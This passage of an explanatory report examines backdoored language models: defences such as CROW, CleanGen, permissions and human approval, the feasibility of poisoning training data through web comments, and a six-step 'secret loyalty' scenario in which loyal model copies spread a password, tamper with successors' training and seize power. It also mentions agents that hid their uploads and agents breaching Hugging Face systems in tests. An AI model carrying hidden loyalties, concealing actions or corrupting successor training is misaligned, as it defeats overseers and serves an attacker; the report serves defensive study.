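L_LM is the usual training objective, and α sets how much consistency counts.

The table shows average attack success rates over five attacks, each of which used 500 poisoned examples.

| Model | Payload | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Slanted sentiment | 33% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Forced refusal | 84% | 66% | 4.7% |
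| Llama 2 13B | Slanted sentiment | 57% | 30% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | Forced refusal | 90% | 63% | 7.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Slanted sentiment | 53% | 43% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Forced refusal | 85% | 78% | 1.7% |

Two results for forced refusal were weaker than the averages, with the attack still succeeding 20% and 25% of the time. Raising α cut the 20% rate to below 3%. CROW also cut the success rate of a code attack from 63% to 0.9% in one model and from 73% to 3.0% in another, though the payload was a harmless extra line rather than a real security hole.

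CROW needed only 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor, but it can make a model's answers less helpful. GPT-4o mini rated each model's helpfulness out of 10. For the Mistral models with a forced-refusal backdoor, the average fell from 5.2 to 4.5. For the Llama 2 7B models with slanted sentiment, it rose from 2.5 to 3.8, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 5.3. Doubling α in a coding model eliminated the remaining successful attacks but lowered its rating from 3.95 to 3.23.

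Das and colleagues had much less success with CROW than Min and colleagues did, perhaps because Das and colleagues poisoned at least 5% of the fine-tuning data, whereas Min and colleagues poisoned less than 1%. Min and colleagues have not tested CROW on backdoors made by replacing parts of a model, so its effect on them is unknown.

α is also hard to choose in practice. The researchers had the trigger, so they could test whether a setting worked. A defender without it can measure how much a repair has reduced helpfulness, but not whether the backdoor is gone.

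### Checking each token against a reference model

CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and checks its output as it writes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, start from the observation that a triggered model gives the attacker's chosen tokens a far higher probability than another model would. For each token xₜ, CleanGen calculates a suspicion score:

sₜ = P(xₜ) / P_ref(xₜ)

P is the probability the suspect model assigns to a token, and P_ref is the probability a reference model assigns to it given the same preceding text. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice.

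Suppose the suspect model gives a token a probability of 90%. If the reference model gives it 30%, the score is 3 and CleanGen keeps the token. If the reference model gives it 3%, the score is 30 and CleanGen replaces it. Models often give ordinary words slightly different probabilities, and the threshold is high so that CleanGen doesn't replace those words. On requests without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens.

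| Payload | Success without CleanGen | Success with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted sentiment | 35% | 2% |
| Favouring a chosen brand | 20% | 0% |
| Harmless extra line of code | 45% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, triggered over several turns | 65% | 2% |
| Harmful answers, triggered in one turn | 77% | 3% |

CleanGen hardly changed helpfulness ratings. Each token took 1.19 to 1.5 times as long to generate, 1.3 times on average. CleanGen saves time by having the reference model check four tokens at once. The operator also has to keep this second model in memory.

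The reference model can be weaker than the suspect one, but it must divide text into the same tokens. It can even have a backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it. Such a model is much easier to find than one that is certainly clean, but the requirement still rules out some convenient choices, such as a related model from the same publisher or one trained on the same poisoned web pages.

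### Limits that need no knowledge of the trigger

An agent can do only what its harness and computer allow, so restricting either can limit the damage. Matsuoka gives five conditions for theft. Removing any one of them, such as the agent's access to the secret, prevents the theft, and only one of the five involves the trigger.

Help Net Security lists four such limits among Microsoft's recommendations:

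- Give the agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that tidies invoices needs one folder, not the accountant's saved passwords.
- Run the code it produces in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a disposable virtual machine. If the agent deletes its working folder there, the user loses a copy.
- Restrict outgoing network traffic, for example to a list of approved addresses.
- Require a person to approve high-impact tool calls, such as those that run commands or change permissions.

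These are recommendations, and the article doesn't measure how much harm they prevent. The reasoning behind them is still strong, because they also work against prompt injection and ordinary mistakes. In the earlier example of expected harm, nine compromised computers cost $10,000 each, or $90,000 in total. If the agent had run on disposable machines that held nothing valuable and cost $200 each to investigate and replace, the backdoor would have been just as reliable, but the same nine attacks would have cost $1,800.

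Each limit makes the agent less useful. A coding agent without network access can't download the libraries a program needs, and an agent without email access can't answer emails. A company can keep more of the agent's usefulness by granting access for one task at a time.

Reviewing approval requests uses up people's attention. Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls a day, five of which run new programs or change permissions. A person can read five requests carefully, but if the harness requires approval for all 300, the person will probably start to approve them without reading. Each request should also show the actual command, not just the agent's description of it, since the agents in *SilentCall* didn't mention their uploads.

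Some harm comes from actions the agent must be able to take. A shopping agent has to spend money, so restricting its permissions won't stop it from buying the wrong brand, although a spending limit caps the loss. A sandbox doesn't contain insecure code either, because the user eventually runs the finished program outside it. The code therefore needs scanners and reviewers, and the finished program should have few permissions.

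### Which defences suit which harms

The percentages below are attack success rates before and after the defence. "No figure" means that the studies described above didn't measure it.

| Defence | Refusals and lost safeguards | Broad misalignment | Slanted answers | Insecure code | Harmful tool calls and commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on good examples | Unreliable | Nearly removes it | Unreliable | Unreliable | Backdoors survived in several experiments |
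| Microsoft's scanner | Found 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply | No figure | No figure, and topic triggers are hard to extract | Found 5 of 6 models | No figure |
| Weight comparison | Reveals tampering if the original is clean | Same | Same | Same | Same, and most informative for direct edits |
| CROW | Refusals: 84–90% to 2–7% | No figure | 33–57% to 0.5–2% | Harmless extra line: 63–73% to 1–3% | No figure |
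| CleanGen | Harmful answers: 65–77% to 2–3% | No figure | 20–35% to 0–2% | Harmless extra line: 45% to 0% | No figure |
| Few permissions and isolation | No help | Limit what an agent can do, not its advice | No help | Limit the damage if they also apply to the finished program | Limit the loss |
| Restricted network access | No help | Limits what an agent can do | No help | Little help | Stops downloads from and uploads to unapproved addresses |
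| Human approval | Little help | Can stop an agent's worst actions | Little help, since the reader may not notice the slant | Code review can catch flaws | Can stop a visible command |

Researchers have measured the repair methods mainly on what a model writes, while limits on access mainly restrict what an agent does. A company that uses a backdoored model for both chat and programming would therefore need repair as well as access limits.

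### Why a command is easier to block than a slanted summary

A harness can test a command before it runs. Let D be the list of approved addresses. The rule for a network connection a is then

allow(a) = 1 if the destination of a is in D, and 0 otherwise

A user can restrict an agent to a list of approved network addresses. If a triggered agent then tries to fetch a program from the attacker's server, the connection fails because the server's address is not on the list. The rule doesn't depend on the trigger, the model or anyone's intentions, so it works the first time the payload appears. It may also block a legitimate download, but the user will notice and can add the address.

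No comparable rule exists for slanted summaries. The earlier statement that a company had "streamlined its workforce" was accurate, and a model without a backdoor might have written it. A filter that blocked favourable sentences about companies would block many good summaries.

Such a filter would also work poorly against Yan and colleagues' backdoor, which raised the share of negative answers about abortion from 10% to 32%. If an operator blocked every negative answer, about 10 of every 32 blocked answers would have been negative even without the backdoor. If the model had no backdoor, every blocked answer would be a mistake. The operator would also be introducing a new slant by removing all negative answers.

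Readers of a summary also can't easily judge whether to approve it, because they usually haven't read the original article. An easier check is to ask another company's model for a second summary and look for facts that only one of them includes.

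## How likely these harms are outside the laboratory

Restricting an agent makes it less useful, so how tightly a company should restrict one depends partly on how likely an attack is. Nearly all the evidence on backdoored language models comes from experiments in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves. These experiments show that an attack can work, but not whether anyone has tried one outside the laboratory.

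### Observed attacks

Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks on AI agents into four levels. Level A is a controlled experiment. Level B is worrying behaviour in a released product, without proof of malice. Level C is a confirmed attack outside a laboratory, and level D is a claim with no supporting technical observation. Almost all research on backdoors in language models is at level A. DeepSeek-R1's flawed code would be at level B, if the effect is real.

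Two statements bear on level C. Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, its method of editing a few neurons, according to Help Net Security and ITPro. Matsuoka looked for a much larger event, in which many copies of an agent carry the same dormant behaviour and a later message makes them destroy data and backups together. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public incident that included every step, though some steps had happened separately, such as worms spreading through software packages.

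Neither statement rules out smaller attacks, such as somebody fine-tuning a model to steal one company's passwords. The victim might never learn that the model was responsible, because investigators would find a stolen password and an ordinary-looking command in a log, and could easily blame prompt injection or a careless employee.

A lack of reports is better evidence against many attacks than against a few. If each real attack had a 30% chance of becoming public, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 17% for five attacks (0.7⁵) and about 0.08% for 20 (0.7²⁰). The 30% is a guess, and the figure for slanted answers is probably much lower.

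### Incidents that involve no backdoor

Several other attacks cause the same losses as a backdoor, so people can easily mistake them for evidence of a backdoor. Matsuoka sorts these attacks by where the malicious part is.

| Attack | Location of the malicious part | What the victim has to replace or remove |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a model | The weights | The model |
| Malicious file on a model-sharing site | Ordinary code packaged with the weights | The file, and anything it installed |
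| Poisoned software package | A library or tool that a developer installs | The package, and anything it installed |
| Poisoned memory or plugin | Notes or tools that the agent reuses | The notes or the plugin |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads during a task | The text |

A company that offers a model as an online service can also simply keep what its customers type, for which it needs no backdoor.

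Attackers already use poisoned code against programmers. Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026) describes a group that offered programmers fake jobs and sent them an infected technical test. The security company Expel attributes the group to North Korea and says the group's malware took data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets on 2,726 developers' machines. The wallets held up to $12 million, though Expel could not confirm that the group withdrew all of it. Another North Korean group has had a way to infect private code repositories since April 2026.

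The groups used AI to write code and invent convincing companies, but the language models did what their users asked. A backdoored coding agent could steal the same wallets, but an infected job test is much simpler and lets the attacker pick the victims.

### Who could plant a backdoor

An employee who can change a model's weights before release is in the strongest position to plant a backdoor, and Zeng and colleagues regard such insiders as the main danger for companies that keep their models private. Few people have that access, but almost anyone can publish a modified copy of an open-weight model, and Zeng and colleagues say that people who run their own agents often use such copies. The copies may be compressed to fit on a smaller computer, fine-tuned for a particular job, or merged from several models.

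In 2023, the security company Mithril Security showed how easy it is to publish a tampered model. It edited GPT-J-6B, an early open-weight model, to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. The model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. This was a demonstration, so it provides little evidence of how many people an attacker could persuade to download such a model and give it access to anything valuable.

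Checking every published copy would be a large job. Zeng and colleagues report detection rates, which Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam had found lacking in Microsoft's article. A detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of edited test models without needing the original, and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. In *Two Loops* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counts over 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. At a 9.7% error rate, the detector would flag about 9,700 of them even if all were clean. Kirkwood also doubts that catching experimental edits proves much about catching an attacker who designs around the detector.

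An intruder could also try to replace a popular file on the site that distributes it. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its own agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, during security tests with some safeguards off. That incident was not a backdoor attack, but it shows that such a site can be breached. Users who check a file's hash would notice a replacement only if they got the correct hash from somewhere the intruder had not altered.

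### Exposure through Chinese open-weight models

Much of the public argument about hidden behaviour concerns models from China. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* after a seven-month inquiry into how American companies use Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairs found that the models had become widespread in the American economy, though the extent of their use was hard to track.

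*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the American tokens handled by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This could understate their use, since OpenRouter doesn't record the use of models that companies run on their own computers. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access online. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on one from Moonshot.

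Adoption affects how much damage a backdoor could do, because it changes N, the number of uses in the formula for expected harm, but it is not evidence that a backdoor exists. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that when the inquiry began, John Moolenaar, one of its two chairs, alleged that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". The final report warns that ordinary security evaluations may miss problems. Uren calls its account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy" and notes that hard-to-detect flaws are possible in any AI system. Matsuoka likewise treats a model's national origin as no evidence either way.

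A backdoor could come from the model's developer or from a stranger who republishes the model, and a user can do much more to guard against the stranger. DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, accepts only secure file formats, and treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Only the last of these precautions helps against a dishonest developer.

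A developer has better access to its model than any other attacker, but also a lot to lose. Anyone can keep a copy of a published model and examine it years later with better tools, and one proven backdoor could drive away customers everywhere. A government that ordered the backdoor might care less about those losses. Cursor told the committees that it was considering a move away from Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. A company could have that concern without suspecting a backdoor.

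### Whether poisoned web text would reach a training corpus

An attacker with no access to any model could still publish text and hope that a developer trains on it. A study by Souly and colleagues, published by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025, did the most to make this look practical. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

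The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. An outsider's text first has to get past the crawler that collects web pages and the filters that remove poor ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often that would happen to comments posted under articles and blog posts:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page kept)

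They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the attack by replacing existing comments in the archived pages with their own text. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The pages then had to pass three filters, which kept 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them, or 5.5% overall. The result is

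0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who tried pages at random would need to try about 250/0.0013 ≈ 190,000 of them to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider within reach of automated commenting. Most of those pages have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than that. An attacker who went only to pages with comments would need about 250/(0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 pages.

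That number is probably too low, because it assumes that the crawler visits every page the attacker chose and that no site blocks the comments. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on test sites they ran themselves, with settings that allowed anonymous posting. They also tested only one set of filters, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged about 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 short comments might have no effect.

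Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the poison meant to cause gibberish, the attack used in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims survived. Rewriting therefore gives less protection against attackers who plant such claims than against those who try to make a model produce gibberish.

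Changing a model's beliefs was not easy either. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one of two competing companies, then post-trained them on clean conversations. The table shows how much more often the poisoned models favoured that company than clean models did.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
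| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the slant had mostly disappeared after post-training, especially in the larger models. Zhang and colleagues had found a lasting bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the evidence conflicts. Graf and colleagues also did not test a backdoor with a trigger. Clean post-training may be less effective against that kind, and it even strengthened the command backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested.

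Some developers are easier targets than others. Graf and colleagues point out that smaller languages have less text online, so the same number of comments would make up a larger share of it. Developers who publish their data and filters also let an attacker test a comment before posting it.

### The sceptical case

A sceptic can argue that criminals don't need backdoored models. The infected job tests reached thousands of machines without anyone tampering with a model. A prompt injection can make a clean agent run a command, and the attacker can rewrite the injection if it fails. Someone who publishes a backdoored model has to wait for a suitable victim to download it and set off the trigger. Kirkwood thinks the term "sleeper agent" makes a supply chain attack sound rather dramatic.

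This argument seems right about most attackers at present, but it is weaker for those who want to stay hidden for a long time or reach many organisations at once. A backdoor needs no suspicious instruction in the victim's files, and every new copy of the model contains it. Easy attacks also become harder as companies learn to block them. If filters for prompt injection improve and nobody checks model weights, some attackers will probably tamper with the weights instead.

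Sceptics can also object that the most successful experiments used a lot of poisoned data. Half of BadAgent's training data for each task was poisoned, and Kerkoporta's success rates in unfamiliar repositories fell sharply when less of the data was poisoned. The amount hardly matters to an attacker who publishes a finished model, but it matters to an outsider who has to get poisoned text past someone else's filters.

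Discussions of how likely these harms are outside the laboratory usually start from the 250-document study, where the poison was a tiny share of the training data but the payload was only gibberish. When Hu and colleagues planted a command and then post-trained their models, 250 documents had no effect, 2,500 left a weak backdoor, and strong results took about 500,000. Based on Graf and colleagues' survival rates, it would take about 63,000 comments to get 2,500 documents into a corpus. Getting 500,000 in would take over 12 million comments, each about four times as long as the ones Graf and colleagues tested.

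An attacker who owns websites would not be limited by the number of comments, and might get more pages past the filters by writing them with the filters in mind. But nobody has yet shown an outsider's text passing through a realistic pipeline, surviving post-training and producing a harmful command in a large model. Each step has some support from a different experiment, with a different payload and different models. Matsuoka warns against treating such a combination as an observed result.

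The evidence is also mixed on whether findings from small models apply to larger ones. Direct edits and fine-tuning attacks have worked on models of around 30 billion parameters, a size that companies use. For poisoned pretraining, the effect of model size depends on the payload. The command planted by Hu and colleagues became more reliable as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, while the slant planted by Graf and colleagues faded more in larger models. Extending either trend to a model hundreds of times larger is guesswork.

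### Secret loyalties

In the most serious scenario, an AI system secretly serves one person or group and helps them take power. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation describes as a rough note, calls this hidden goal a secret loyalty. In one version, the model pursues the goal all the time, so there is no trigger and it isn't strictly a backdoor. In another, the model pursues it only after seeing a password. In a third, the password only removes the model's safeguards, and an insider then uses the model's help to plant a secret loyalty in its successors.

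With a password, the route to disaster has six steps:

1. An attacker plants the loyalty during training.
2. The model passes the developer's audits.
3. AI systems take over nearly all of the company's AI research.
4. An insider puts the password into the code or the system prompt, and copies of the model that see it pass it on to others.
5. The loyal copies tamper with the training of later models, so that those are loyal too.
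6. The later models, by then far more capable than people, seize power for the attacker.

Experiments have shown that hidden behaviours can be planted in a model, but most of these were very simple, such as producing a phrase or a fixed command. A model loyal to a particular person or group would have to work out what serves them in situations its training examples didn't cover, and keep doing so over a long project. The *Terminator* experiment comes closest to this, because the model adopted harmful goals that were absent from its training data, but it only talked about them, and they served nobody in particular. More capable models might learn loyalty more easily, since they need fewer examples to infer what somebody wants.

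In January 2026, Forethought believed that audits which only question a model could probably catch a secret loyalty, but it expected this to change as models get better at concealment. A loyalty activated by a password is much harder for an auditor to find than one that is always active, which can show up in any test. The laboratory evidence on audits is mixed. The Sleeper Agents backdoors often survived safety training, yet a simple probe could detect when they were active. Microsoft's scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, which a secret loyalty would not require.

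In Forethought's view, the danger becomes catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. Claude Code discovered the idea behind Lazarus, which shows that a model can already contribute something original to AI research. But people had asked it to look, and they spent months developing and testing the idea. Of the six steps, matching human experts depends least on the attacker, since AI companies are trying to reach that level anyway.

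A worked example by Matsuoka can illustrate how a password might spread between agents. It has two types of agent, and each compromised agent passes the harmful state to fewer than one other agent of its own type on average. But each type also infects the other, so the number of new cases per round grows by a factor of 1.092 each round, reaching about 2.4 times the starting number after ten rounds. Isolating the agents and controlling what they store cuts the factor to 0.381, so the spread soon dies out. Matsuoka chose the inputs for illustration, so the example shows how much isolation could matter but can't be used to predict how fast a password would really spread.

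Data written by one model can covertly change another, as number lists did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments and screened data did in the study by Balcells Obeso and others. But researchers set up both of those transfers. A loyal model would have to arrange one itself, inside a company that might be watching, and aim it at a much more capable successor. The transfer would also be harder if the company kept a tamper-proof record of all its training data, as Forethought recommends.

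No experiment tests the last step, which is whether loyal systems could seize power. That would depend on who else had advanced AI, what the systems controlled and how quickly people reacted, and backdoor research does not study any of these.

Because all six steps have to succeed, small disagreements about each one compound, and two people who have read the same experiments can reach very different conclusions. As an illustration, if each step had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 1.6% chance. At 90% each, it would have a 53% chance.

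The sceptic's point about easier attacks also applies to insiders. Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies don't reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely used model with another. An insider could then fine-tune a loyal copy openly on their own machine and swap it in after the audit, without poisoning the company's training data. Forethought treats this as a problem for the company's ordinary security, because better auditing methods can't help with a model that is never audited.
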